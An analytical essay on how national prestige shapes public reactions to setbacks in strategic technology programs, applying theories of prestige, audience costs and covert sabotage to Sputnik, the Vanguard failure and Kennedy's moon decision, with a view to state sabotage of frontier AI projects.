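# National prestige in strategic technology programs and how publics react to setbacks

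## Prestige, setbacks and quiet responses: the terms and the question

Governments sometimes present a costly, visible technology program to their people as proof of national greatness. The United States did so with the moon landings and Iran with uranium enrichment, and some politicians and commentators now speak of artificial intelligence in the same way. Such prestige programs can suffer setbacks, as when a rival reaches the goal first, a rocket explodes on the pad, a foreign intelligence service sabotages machinery and denies it, or an air force bombs the site.

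Can a government stay silent when someone damages a program it has told its people embodies the nation? Silence lets it avoid having to retaliate and gives it time to repair the damage and choose its next step. National pride may rule out silence, because citizens who have come to see the program as their own may demand a response. The question matters for frontier AI projects, which are private or public efforts to build the most capable AI systems of their time. A state that fears a rival's AI project may consider sabotaging it, and the danger of escalation then depends partly on whether the rival's leaders can leave the sabotage unanswered.

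### Prestige and status

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, the political scientist Barry O'Neill distinguished prestige from quality and reputation, which people often confuse with it. A country has a quality if it is accomplished, a reputation if others think it is, and prestige if, roughly, each of the others thinks that the rest think so. In an earlier paper, *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (2006), he linked prestige to power, arguing that it matters strategically when a state wants the support of others who would rather join whichever side most of the rest are joining.

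Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, starts from the same idea of beliefs about beliefs and concludes that a state can hold prestige for a quality it lacks, as long as others believe that others believe it has that quality. Prestige is a shared belief that others admire a state for some quality, such as technical skill, while status is the state's rank relative to other states. The two tend to move together, and both are scarce because an ability attracts less admiration as more states acquire it.

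Under this definition, damage that nobody outside the program hears about lowers the quality but not the prestige, while a trivial failure that everyone watches together can reduce prestige without affecting the quality. A government that cares mainly about prestige therefore has reason to fear the announcement of damage more than the damage itself.

O'Neill also asked why states seek prestige from bombs and rockets when they could seek it from literacy or good government. He answered in the Institute for Advanced Study essay that prestige needs a clear public threshold, such as landing on the moon, flying faster than sound or testing a nuclear weapon. When a state crosses one, each observer can be confident that the others have noticed too. Literacy rises gradually, so no one can name the day it was achieved. One may add that a program is easier for an enemy to hurt before it crosses its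 threshold, because an achievement such as a moon landing cannot be undone. But a delay to the program may pass without any public moment of failure.

### What makes a program prestigious

Many prestige programs look like poor investments. *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (Musgrave and Nexon, 2018) compares the American moon program with the treasure fleets of Ming China, which sailed to the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433. It found little sign that the Ming court expected military or economic gain from the voyages. The Yongle emperor had usurped the throne and wanted to show that foreign rulers acknowledged themselves as his tributaries. Musgrave and Nexon argue that in both cases leaders spent heavily to secure their claim to lead, and stopped when the challenge to that claim had passed.

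According to Barnhart, states look for three features in such an investment. It must be exclusive, because an achievement that others can easily copy wins little admiration. It must be visible, because a secret success may make a state safer but cannot change what people believe about each other's beliefs. And non-experts must be able to understand it, or at least attach a meaning to it, without a specialist's explanation. It does not have to be militarily useful. Barnhart cites fifteenth-century cannons that were too large for armies to take along, and countries that own a single aircraft carrier of doubtful value.

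These features also explain when one state's program provokes another's. Barnhart argues that a prestige race begins when a state slightly lower in rank does something conspicuous in a field on which the leading state bases its claim to leadership. Leading states prefer things as they are and respond late, but once they accept that their rank is in danger, they tend to overspend. Britain followed this course in Africa. In 1879 Lord Salisbury, the future prime minister, held that it was in Britain's interest for as little as possible to happen. France nearly doubled its African holdings between 1890 and 1894, and by 1895 both British parties had embraced expansion, although the French gains hardly threatened Britain's physical safety.

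Domestic politics can speed this up. Barnhart notes that opposition parties in democracies can make an issue of "falling behind" to push leaders towards assertive spending, though opponents can also attack the expense. Prestige also affects how ordinary citizens see themselves. People who identify with an admired nation gain some esteem from it and lose some when the admiration fades. This link to self-image is the part of the theory that would have to explain any public demand for a response to sabotage.

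Barnhart thought in February 2022 that AI fit the pattern less well than spaceflight. Major AI breakthroughs were exclusive enough, but outsiders often had trouble seeing them or understanding what they meant.

### Setbacks and foreign culprits

A setback is any event that makes a prestige program look worse. When a rival state overtakes the program, as the Soviet Union did to the United States by launching the satellite Sputnik in 1957, it causes embarrassment but no damage. Citizens may want more money for science or a new government, but they have no offence to avenge. An accident is a domestic matter, and people direct their anger at engineers, contractors and ministers.

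Sabotage and open attack differ from other setbacks because a foreign actor carries them out. Sabotage here means deliberate damage by a foreign state that does not admit it, while an open attacker makes no serious effort to hide. A leader can fail to retaliate only in these two cases, so evidence about rivals and accidents can show how much people care about a program but cannot show directly what they think of an unanswered attack.

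In practice, sabotage and accidents are hard to tell apart. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) distinguishes covert operations, which hide the sponsor, from clandestine ones, which also hide the act. A clandestine saboteur can make the damage look like the result of bad parts or bad engineering, as the makers of the Stuxnet computer virus did with Iran's centrifuges. The victim then doubts its own scientists. In the paper's mathematical model, this deception becomes less effective as a government grows more confident that an enemy is capable of it, because the government then discounts its own failures, any of which might be sabotage. A public could presumably reason the same way and start to suspect foreign sabotage in ordinary accidents.

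The victim has choices too. Baram (2021), in *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?*, lists four:

- **Full concealment.** The government says nothing, which spares it any obligation to respond and lets it study the intruder.
- **Partial concealment.** The damage is too visible to deny, so the government blames something else, such as a technical malfunction.
- **Disclosure without attribution.** The government admits an attack but names nobody. Singapore did this in 2018 after intruders stole 1.5 million medical records, including the prime minister's.
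- **Disclosure with attribution.** The government names the culprit in public, as Germany did in September 2021 when it accused Russian military intelligence of targeting its politicians.

Partial concealment can extend to events that the whole public notices. Sommer and Baram point out in *The Blame Game* that a state could attribute even a nationwide power cut to technical failure.

A quiet response means denying a setback, playing it down, or not retaliating publicly, whatever the government does in secret. The term therefore covers more than concealment. A government that names the attacker and then does nothing visible has still responded quietly, and it may have made its position harder because the public now knows who it failed to punish.

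### The price of doing nothing

The political science term "audience cost" seems to fit this penalty. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and this audience cost grows as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down.

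The term "audience cost" only partly fits silence after sabotage. Strictly, an audience cost is the support a leader loses for failing to act on a public threat or commitment. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, insist on this narrow sense and separate it from citizens' anger at a leader who they think has let the nation's honor suffer, which doesn't require a prior threat. They borrow an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which someone who is publicly challenged to a game of chicken and declines has already played and lost.

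The distinction matters because the evidence for the two costs differs so much. Snyder and Borghard examined international crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which a public punished a leader simply for making an empty threat. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to trap themselves, and voters cared more about whether the policy was sensible than whether it matched earlier words. They did find plenty of evidence that publics care about national honor. A leader who stays silent about sabotage therefore risks mainly the honor cost, and adds the audience cost only if they had earlier promised to punish anyone who interfered with the program. Praising the program as the nation's pride is not such a promise, although voters may hear it as one if a leader has done it for years.

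### Why both sides may prefer silence

During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying daily combat missions. The US government kept the Soviet role secret for about half a century. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson treats this as one case of a common practice in which adversaries collude, usually tacitly, to keep a limited war from escalating.

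His reasoning, as Winter-Levy (2019) sets it out in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, rests on two dangers. Hawkish opinion at home can force a leader to retaliate, and each side may read the other's moves as worse than they are. Secrecy helps with both by keeping the provocation from people who would demand revenge and by showing the adversary that the other side still wants limits. Even after newspapers report the provocation, a government can still signal restraint by refusing to confirm it, because official acknowledgment has different political consequences from public knowledge.

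In the H-Diplo/ISSF *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), John Schuessler counted 12 of the book's 16 interventions as fitting the theory in both outcome and process. Two objections from that discussion matter more here than the count. Jessica Weeks argued that a democratic leader who hides a response looks passive, and that voters may punish apparent weakness. Carson conceded that he had not developed the point at length, and suggested that leaders can reassure hawks through closed briefings or by pairing secret action with a milder public response. Schuessler objected that the wars in the book were ones that great powers could tolerate losing, and he doubted that the same restraint would hold in a conflict over Taiwan. The same doubt may apply to a government that believes its whole future depends on one program.

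In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson said that secrecy in peacetime covert action often has causes other than the one his theory describes. Sabotage of a laboratory or a data center outside any war would be peacetime covert action, so his theory supplies a motive for silence there but no tested prediction.

### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that national pride makes silence costly joins several steps, and all of them have to hold:

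1. The public learns of the damage.
2. It blames a foreign state.
3. It feels the damage as a national loss.
4. It wants a visible answer.
5. It punishes a leader who gives none.

A simple product keeps the steps apart:

**Expected cost of silence = P(public learns) × P(foreign state blamed, given that it learns) × support lost if the damage goes unanswered**

P stands for probability. The last term combines steps 3 to 5 and includes only the extra support a leader loses by staying quiet rather than responding visibly. It excludes anger about the damage itself, which a leader might face either way. The formula is a way to sort evidence, not an established model.

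As an invented example, suppose the public has a 50 percent chance of learning of the damage and, if it learns, a 40 percent chance of blaming a foreign state. Suppose also that, if it does blame one, the leader's silence would lower approval by 10 points. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10, or 2 points. If years of patriotic publicity double that drop to 20 points, the expected loss rises to 4 points. A leader might still accept that loss, because a visible response can lead to escalation, expense or deaths.

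The government only partly controls these terms. In the German case that Baram describes, a private security company had exposed the hacking group in April 2021, five months before the German government spoke publicly, so full concealment was no longer possible. Winter-Levy observes that commercial satellite images and amateur investigators have made such exposure more common. By contrast, *Responding to Uncertainty*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found that late discovery and uncertain attribution lower public support for retaliation after both covert physical attacks and cyberattacks.

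### The rival hypothesis

Pride could also reduce the support a government expects to lose by staying silent. A government that has staked its image on a program has more reason to hide damage to it, to protect that image and to deny the attacker a triumph. Its supporters have more reason to believe an official who says that little was lost. In the invented example, if pride doubles the support at stake but also leads the government to halve the chance that anyone finds out, the expected loss returns to 2 points. If citizens also believe the reassurance, the expected loss falls below 2 points.

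A government cannot hide every failure, because a prestige program depends on public display and some televised launches will fail. The formula also leaves out the risk that voters who discover a cover-up will punish the deceit, even if they would have forgiven the damage.

The two hypotheses differ most clearly once the public has learned of an attack and blamed a foreign state. The first predicts that silence then does a leader more political harm if the damaged program was a source of national pride. The rival predicts little difference, or less harm, along with more concealment before the public finds out. The historical record is a poor test because, as in the debate over audience costs, leaders tend to avoid actions that they expect to hurt them politically. Those who foresee an outcry will hide the damage or strike back, so the recorded cases of silence come disproportionately from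 leaders who judged that they could withstand the public reaction.

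## Sputnik and the failed Vanguard launch, 1957 to 1958

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik 1 was a polished metal sphere, 22 inches across and weighing 184 pounds, that did little except send out a radio signal people on the ground could pick up. The United States had announced plans for its own satellite two years earlier, and most Americans who thought about it had assumed their country would be first. President Dwight Eisenhower could not conceal the setback, so he played it down, and how that response hurt him is unusually well documented. Commentators still speak of a "Sputnik moment", and many used the phrase when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in January 2025.

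### From Sputnik to Explorer

The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a multinational research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Eisenhower's administration gave the work to the Navy, which had to develop a new rocket, Vanguard. The administration accepted a slower schedule so that it could share the data with foreign scientists and leave the military missile programs undisturbed. In September 1956 an Army rocket from Wernher von Braun's team had already reached an altitude of 682 miles. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the 2024 book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, von Braun had been warned not to put a satellite in the nose cone. Four days after Sputnik, the deputy secretary of defense told Eisenhower that the Army could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier.

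The Soviet engineers put being first ahead of science. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) recounts that they had fallen behind with a satellite of more than 1,000 kilograms and switched to a basic design they called the "simple satellite". Barnhart notes that it carried no scientific instruments and that its battery lasted three weeks. These limits did not matter for prestige, because reaching orbit was an achievement the public could clearly recognize.

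Sputnik 2, launched on November 3, weighed about 1,120 pounds and carried a dog, Laika. The Navy had planned a dozen Vanguard tests, with no serious attempt at orbit before the seventh. But after two Soviet successes, the press treated the next test, Vanguard TV3, as the American answer. American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* describes four days of postponed countdowns at Cape Canaveral, where the Navy had given reporters launch times and viewing points because the project was officially open science. On December 6 the rocket rose about four feet, fell back onto the pad and exploded in front of television cameras. The blast threw the satellite clear, and it kept beeping. Headline writers called it "Flopnik" and "Stayputnik", and a Soviet delegate to the United Nations asked American colleagues whether they would like technical assistance for backward nations.

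The Army, which had received permission to try in November, launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on January 31, 1958.

### What the first polls found

Polls from the first weeks after Sputnik show a much milder reaction among the American public than the panic usually described. Plenty of people did say at the time that the public was panicking, and *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky". James Killian, who became Eisenhower's science adviser in November 1957, later wrote that a crisis of confidence had swept the country like a forest fire.

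Gallup interviewed Americans between October 11 and 14, a week after the launch. As Barnhart reports, only half expressed surprise that the Soviets had got there first, and 61 percent thought satellites would probably serve good purposes. A year later the social psychologist Donald Michael went through other surveys at a government-linked seminar, whose proceedings survive as the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). The main results were these:

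| Pollster | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion Research Corporation | Where the US stood against the Soviet Union | 46% at least level; 36% behind but would catch up; 13% dangerously behind |
| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | Whether Sputnik was a blow to American prestige | 50% yes |
| Gallup | Who would make the next great scientific advance | 60% the United States |
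| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, in Minnesota | Whether the US could launch a satellite within 30 days | 65% yes |
| Sidney Hollander Associates, in Baltimore | How the Russians had managed it | 54% did not know; 25% the Russians try harder; 10% they are better at such things |

Michael concluded that public concern was not great, and he put the word "only" before the Gallup prestige figure. Another reader could stress that half of a sample in two large cities saw a blow to national prestige, and that 49 percent of the Opinion Research Corporation's respondents thought their country was behind. These figures rule out general panic, but they are consistent with a public that noticed a loss of rank and expected to regain it soon.

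Ignorance explains some of the calm. Six months before Sputnik's launch, half of American adults had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what one was, and weeks of newspaper explanations barely changed that share. Confidence that the United States would soon launch its own satellite also helps explain the calm. The Minnesotans who expected a launch within 30 days had to wait almost four months, and Vanguard exploded during that time.

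Interviewers who talked to people at length reached similar conclusions. The political analyst Samuel Lubell found no panic or hysteria in the weeks after the launch, though in New Jersey he sensed misgivings beneath the apparent unconcern and a feeling that the country had to do something to catch up. In 1960 the political scientist Gabriel Almond judged that Americans had been neither indifferent to the Sputniks nor panicked by them. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Rhoda Métraux collected children's drawings of the satellite, according to the Library of Congress' *Margaret Mead*, but the drawings are weak evidence of what adults wanted from their government.

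### Concern grew later

Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, dates the change of mood to November and December. In Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* (2017), he says that Sputnik 1 brought more excitement than fear, that Sputnik 2 was harder to dismiss, and that after the Vanguard explosion it looked as if the Soviets could do nothing wrong and the Americans nothing right. Some of his evidence for the early calm is doubtful. He recalls that reporters at Eisenhower's press conference of October 9 asked a couple of questions about Sputnik and then moved on to the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* describes 245 reporters pressing the president on the satellite that day, and dates the conference full of Little Rock questions to a week earlier.

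Later polls do support him on the trend. American Heritage cites Gallup's finding that half of Americans came to believe the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958 more than a third thought Soviet missiles could wipe out most American cities in a few hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s.

But these questions were about nuclear attack, while the October questions had mostly been about scientific standing, so comparing the answers does not show whether the same feeling grew. Someone might worry about missiles without caring who launched the first satellite. People also had another reason to worry after the *Washington Post* summarized the secret Gaither Report in December. In the report, a committee Eisenhower had appointed to study fallout shelters warned that Soviet missiles might leave American bombers almost defenseless by 1959.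 These polls cannot separate the effect of the leak from the effects of Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard failure.

### Alarm in Washington

Michael explained the gap between the polls and the headlines by dividing Americans into policy-makers, "issue-makers" (the press and other authorities), and everyone else. Editors and experts were alarmed, or found alarm useful, and officials took their cue from the newspapers. Both groups assumed that the public was far more aroused than it was. He said that any trauma Sputnik caused was in Washington.

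The historian Yanek Mieczkowski has since developed this view into the main challenge to the panic story. He argues that most Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists created the crisis. Some of them sincerely thought the country was in danger, while others saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable. Defense companies and scientists, who stood to gain contracts and grants, joined in. Private papers from the time support his claim about political motives. George Reedy, an aide to the Democratic Senate leader Lyndon Johnson, advised that the issue, properly handled, would "blast the Republicans out of the water". The Democrats badly needed such an issue because they were divided over racial integration.

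Mieczkowski's account can be overstated. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears*, a 2024 article, finds that fear of the satellites was widespread, though not universal, among the public as well as commentators and congressional officials. According to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, the furor also took several days to build while opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant for national security. The most defensible reading is that the alarm started among elites, partisan motives amplified it, and part of the public came to share it over the winter, mainly as fear of missiles.

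Eisenhower seems to have believed that the public was alarmed. On November 7 he told the National Security Council that he had received information that day that "fear had pervaded the population of the United States". If Michael was right, the president was reacting to a public opinion that existed mostly in the newspapers. A leader deciding how to respond to a setback has to estimate how much harm silence will do, and in this case the estimate was probably too high.

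### American prestige abroad

In 1955 the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "incalculable prestige." Thirteen days after Sputnik's launch, the U.S. Information Agency reported that the prediction had come true. Its *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) called the launch a severe blow to American prestige and found that it had made Soviet propaganda much more believable. It also concluded that near-hysteria in the United States was raising anxiety in friendly countries. The analysis was informal and hasty, but this last finding fits the idea of prestige as a belief about what others believe. Foreigners who might have seen Sputnik as just a small radio in orbit could see that Americans, who ought to know, considered it more important than that.

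Nikita Khrushchev at first treated the first Sputnik as a scientific amusement. According to Scientific American's 2007 account, the outcry in the American press helped persuade his government to go ahead with Sputnik 2.

Twenty-one months after Sputnik, the United States had recovered some of its lost prestige. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) found that most foreign opinion considered the space race about even. Western Europeans still trusted American science in general but thought the Soviets were ahead in space. In Latin America, the United States had regained much of its standing. In India, the Soviet successes had firmly convinced people that the Soviet Union led the world in science. American launches had nowhere restored the wide lead that people credited to the United States before 1957.

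US Information Agency polls from 1960, which Barnhart cites, found more pessimism about the future. In France, 59 percent expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, while 18 percent expected the United States to. It is less certain whether such opinions changed anyone's foreign policy. French support for neutrality rose from 39 to 57 percent in the year to October 1958, but the Fourth Republic also collapsed in those months, and a poll cannot show how much of the rise was due to Sputnik.

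### Eisenhower's calm and its price

Eisenhower told reporters on October 9 that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". His chief of staff dismissed the idea of an "outer-space basketball game". The National Security Council told officials not to talk of a race, because doing so would increase the demand for one. Eisenhower had two other reasons for restraint that he could not mention in public. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no preparations to deploy intercontinental missiles. The Soviets had also set a precedent by sending a satellite over other countries without asking, and this would protect the spy satellites the United States was building.

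The director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, advised Eisenhower to tell Americans that the country could photograph the Soviet Union from high altitude. Eisenhower refused because this would have revealed the reconnaissance flights and admitted that they violated Soviet airspace. He later wrote that he could not reveal secrets that would have reassured people, so he had to ask voters to trust his judgment without giving them the facts. A government that stays quiet about sabotage can easily end up in the same position if it knows that the damage is small but cannot say how it knows.

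Eisenhower's popularity fell in 1957, but Sputnik may have had little to do with it. Gallup measured his approval at 79 percent in January and 57 percent in November. American Heritage gives a steeper drop, from almost 80 percent in late 1956 to 50 percent in late 1957. More than eight of the months between the two Gallup polls came before Sputnik. The economy was weakening, and in September Eisenhower had sent troops to Little Rock to enforce desegregation. The pollster Claude Robinson, who surveyed Americans in the days after the launch and added data after Explorer 1, concluded that the president's popularity had declined in the summer and that Sputnik had not lowered it further.

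Robinson also asked why the United States was behind in missiles. Sixty-nine percent blamed science education, 67 percent national complacency and 63 percent rivalry between the armed services, while only 39 percent said Eisenhower had failed to lead. Respondents could evidently name more than one cause. Robinson headed the Opinion Research Corporation. His finding that 80 percent thought the country was at least even or would soon catch up is close to the 82 percent in the company's figures above. The two reports probably draw on the same survey, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

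Politicians punished Eisenhower more visibly than voters did. Within a day or two of the launch, Senator Stuart Symington, a likely Democratic presidential candidate, blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts for what he called growing communist superiority in missiles. Lyndon Johnson opened Senate hearings on November 25, the day Eisenhower had a mild stroke, and heard officials describe American failings day after day. Even Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon, thought the basketball remark "disastrous in terms of public opinion". Time magazine had predicted in October that Americans would hold the president responsible because they took deep pride in their technical skill. *Status Threat, Campaign Rhetoric, and US Foreign Policy* (Schulman 2025) shows that John F. Kennedy used the issue in his 1960 campaign.

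**The Vanguard launch.** Eisenhower undermined his own calm response to Sputnik at his press conference on October 9, when he insisted that there was no race but said that the United States would put up a satellite in December. This public commitment turned an early test of an unproven rocket into an event on which the country's reputation seemed to rest. When the project slipped, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that the delay had made the country a laughing-stock, and the White House made clear that it would not accept another, although scientists warned of technical problems. Without the promise and the hurry, the Vanguard test rocket, TV3, might have failed with few people watching, as test rockets often do. No poll isolates the explosion's effect on the president's standing, but among the events of that winter it comes closest to an audience cost in the strict sense,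 because he had publicly promised a satellite in December and failed to deliver it.

In his *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union* on January 9, 1958, Eisenhower said he meant to give Americans real confidence in their security and would immediately request an extra $1.3 billion for defense in the current fiscal year. According to the historian Walter McDougall, whom Barnhart quotes, Eisenhower admitted that two-thirds of this, nearly $870 million, was "more to stabilize public opinion" than to meet a real need for faster work.

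Minutes of a National Security Council meeting on the next year's defense budget show the same mixture of motives. Eisenhower reminded his advisers that he had always expected ballistic missiles to matter more psychologically than militarily, and said he still thought the manned bomber was the better weapon. He asked for a budget that met the country's needs "without reflecting excessive concern". When Nixon warned of heavy congressional pressure for a crash missile program, Eisenhower asked him with a smile which party was likely to propose the tax increase to pay for it.

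*Sputnik and the Race for Space* estimates that pressure from Sputnik, the Gaither Report and the Democrats added about $2 billion to the defense budget. The Gaither committee had wanted an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. Eisenhower kept the increase below what his critics demanded, but it was still more than he thought necessary, and he cut spending on hospitals and urban development to offset some of it.

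Eisenhower also gave way on who should run the space program. In February 1958 he wanted to keep it inside the Defense Department, where he thought nobody would waste money on what he called glamour performances. By March his science advisers had persuaded him to accept a civilian agency, and in July he signed the law that created NASA. He and its first administrator later admitted that the agency rested on "psychological values". The same year he accepted a larger federal role in education, through a law that paid for science teaching and student loans. He had begun planning an education bill before Sputnik, so the satellite sped up and enlarged the program but was not its only cause.

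Time reported in January 1958 that Eisenhower had admitted misjudging Sputnik's psychological effect on the world. But when Explorer 1 reached orbit, he still told his press secretary not to make "too great a hullabaloo over this".

### No attacker to punish

Sputnik was a rival's success rather than an attack, so Eisenhower could answer it with better rockets and more physicists without risking a war. These events therefore don't prove that a proud public will force its leaders to respond to a setback.

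Sabotage by a foreign power might have made Eisenhower's calm hurt him more politically, because the public would have had someone to be angry at. But it would also have given him an excuse. The Democrats accused him of negligence, saying he had underfunded the missile program and let the country fall behind, and that charge would have been harder to make if a Soviet agent had tampered with the rocket. There were slight signs that people wanted such an explanation. *U.S. News & World Report* asked whether Russia had stolen the satellite secret from the United States, and a fifth of Gallup's respondents credited the Soviet success to German scientists.

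The American satellite was also hardly a prestige program before October 1957. Eisenhower had treated Vanguard as a modest scientific project with a lower priority than missiles, and half of the public had never heard of satellites. Americans were proud of their technology in general, but nobody had spent years telling them that this satellite was a national symbol. The mild reaction in the October polls therefore cannot show how people would respond to losing a program that their government had celebrated for a decade.

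The behavior of politicians and officials does carry over to sabotage. Opposition politicians had a motive to portray a quiet response as weakness, and they would have the same motive after an attack. Officials overestimated popular alarm because they inferred it from the press. Eisenhower then restored calm mostly through budgets and new agencies, which were available to him because the setback was technical. A president facing the same pressure after sabotage could spend money on repairs and security, but critics could also demand retaliation, and the record of 1957 does not show whether spending would satisfy them.

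## Kennedy and the first manned spaceflight, 1960 to 1963

Eisenhower never asked Americans to judge their country by its satellites, but John F. Kennedy, who succeeded him in January 1961, had told voters the previous autumn that the United States was losing its rank in the world, notably in science. Three months after Kennedy took office, the Soviet Union put the first human into space. He responded as calmly as Eisenhower had to Sputnik, but about six weeks later he asked Congress to fund a moon landing. If a leader's own words can make a calm response politically damaging, Kennedy's presidency should show that effect.

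### The 1960 campaign

Kennedy acknowledged, as Barnhart recounts, that his campaign rested on the single assumption that Americans were uneasy about a drift in their country's vitality and prestige. His favorite evidence was a Gallup poll in which people in nine of ten countries expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States militarily and scientifically by 1970. Schulman found that Kennedy cited this poll in 13 speeches across 11 states and in three of his four televised debates with Richard Nixon, all within 51 days. He was using foreign opinion to move American voters in places such as Maine, Idaho and Ohio. Eisenhower wanted to keep the government's own surveys of foreign opinion private, and Kennedy demanded their release. Ten days before the election, someone leaked two of them to the press, and they showed American prestige falling.

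This was status framing, which means describing an issue as a test of the nation's rank against rivals. Accounts differ on how much of it concerned space. Schulman treats space as a central theme, and Barnhart quotes a Democratic policy council's warning that second place in the space race brought little reward. But the space historian Dwayne Day writes in The Space Review's *Present at the creation* that space came up only occasionally, and the Gallup question that Kennedy repeatedly cited was about military and scientific strength in general.

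Americans already knew that a race was under way before Kennedy's campaign. In December 1959, according to the Marist Poll, Gallup found that 44 percent expected the Soviets to reach the moon first and 35 percent expected the United States to. The campaign probably did more to make Kennedy personally answerable for the result than to make spaceflight a contest.

### A calm reply to Gagarin

Once in office, Kennedy changed his tone. In his inaugural address he invited the Soviet Union to explore the stars with the United States, and in his first State of the Union address he proposed taking space exploration out of the "bitter and wasteful competition" of the Cold War. In March, NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked for extra money to speed up the large Saturn rocket and Apollo, which was then a plan to fly astronauts around the moon without landing. Kennedy approved extra money for Saturn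 but not for Apollo. Schulman reports no backlash against this softer line until April.

On April 12, 1961, the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth. American intelligence had expected the flight, and Kennedy had left instructions not to wake him for it. *The President's News Conference* (1961), from the American Presidency Project, records his answers to reporters that day. He called the flight "a most impressive scientific accomplishment", said he had sent congratulations to Nikita Khrushchev, and pointed out that his own task force had predicted in January that the Soviets would be first. When a reporter mentioned a member of Congress who was tired of seeing the United States come second, Kennedy replied that no one was more tired of it than he was, but that catching up would take time and the news would get worse before it got better. He also tried to shift the comparison away from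 space, suggesting that a cheap way to turn salt water into fresh would dwarf any other scientific accomplishment.

Many journalists and politicians disliked this answer. Hugh Sidey, a reporter with close access to the White House, later wrote that such calm "seemed hardly in the spirit of the New Frontier", Kennedy's slogan. Columnists in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* criticized him, and one accused him of betraying the young, vigorous image he had presented to voters. At a House committee hearing on April 13, Representative James Fulton told officials that Americans wanted to move from second place to first. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, said that Kennedy could lose the 1964 election if he did not respond more strongly.

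### The decision to go to the moon

On the evening of April 14, Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen brought Sidey, who was preparing an article for *Life* magazine, into a meeting in the Cabinet Room. Webb, Dryden, science adviser Jerome Wiesner and the budget director were there, and Kennedy invited Sidey to question them. Day thinks Kennedy and Sorensen remembered the Democrats' jibes about Eisenhower playing golf under a Soviet moon, and wanted a story about a president who took the matter seriously.

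Two days after Gagarin's flight, Sidey watched officials discuss costs of up to $40 billion, and Dryden could not promise that the money would get anyone to the moon. Kennedy tore at the sole of his shoe and said he would listen to anybody who could tell him how to catch up, even the janitor. Sidey left the remark about the janitor out of his *Life* article but included it in a 1963 book. Kennedy was probably both worried and performing, but he no longer wanted to look calm.

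Kennedy had not yet decided on a moon landing. At the end of the meeting, he told Sidey that the real problem was whether to spend so much on space when the country had other pressing needs. Three days later, Cuban exiles backed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and the invasion quickly collapsed. On April 20, Kennedy wrote to Vice President Lyndon Johnson asking him to find a space program that promised dramatic results and in which the United States could win.

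Reporters pressed him on space again the next day, according to a second transcript, the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1961) for April 21. One told Kennedy that he did not seem to be pushing the space program nearly as energetically as he had suggested during the campaign. Another asked whether it was not his responsibility to supply "vigorous leadership". Kennedy answered that the United States should get to the moon before the Russians if it could, but that he would not start spending billions until he knew whether the country could be first. He said the Saturn rocket would still leave it second. The first reporter's complaint comes close to an audience cost in the strict sense, because the reporter was holding Kennedy to his own earlier words.

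In his review, Johnson looked for a goal distant enough to cancel out the Soviet lead in heavy rockets. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Dryden advised on April 22 that the United States had a chance of landing someone on the moon first if it made a determined national effort, in 1967 at the earliest and for about $33 billion. Musgrave and Nexon show that Kennedy looked for the smallest goal that would beat the Soviets. He asked about a laboratory in orbit, a flight around the moon and a robotic landing, but NASA told him that only a manned landing was likely enough to succeed in beating them. On May 25 he proposed a manned landing to Congress. By Musgrave and Nexon's figures, the program cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project.

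### What the polls show

Kennedy's calm response did not visibly reduce his public support. Gallup measured his approval at 78 percent between April 6 and 11, just before Gagarin's flight, and at 83 percent between April 28 and May 3. The Bay of Pigs invasion also took place between the two polls. Gallup found that 61 percent approved of his handling of it and 15 percent disapproved, although the invasion had failed and he was refusing to answer questions about it. In 1962, Time attributed the peak to what political scientists call a rally effect, a rise in support for leaders during an international crisis. A rally over Cuba could have hidden some loss of support over Gagarin, but hiding a large loss would have required an even larger rally.

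In a June 1961 Gallup poll that Schulman cites, 72 percent of Americans thought it important for the United States to be ahead of Russia in space, and 51 percent thought it very important. But more respondents opposed than favored spending the $7 billion to $9 billion that Congress was considering for a moon landing. Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* gives Gallup's figures after Kennedy's speech as 33 percent for and 58 percent against.

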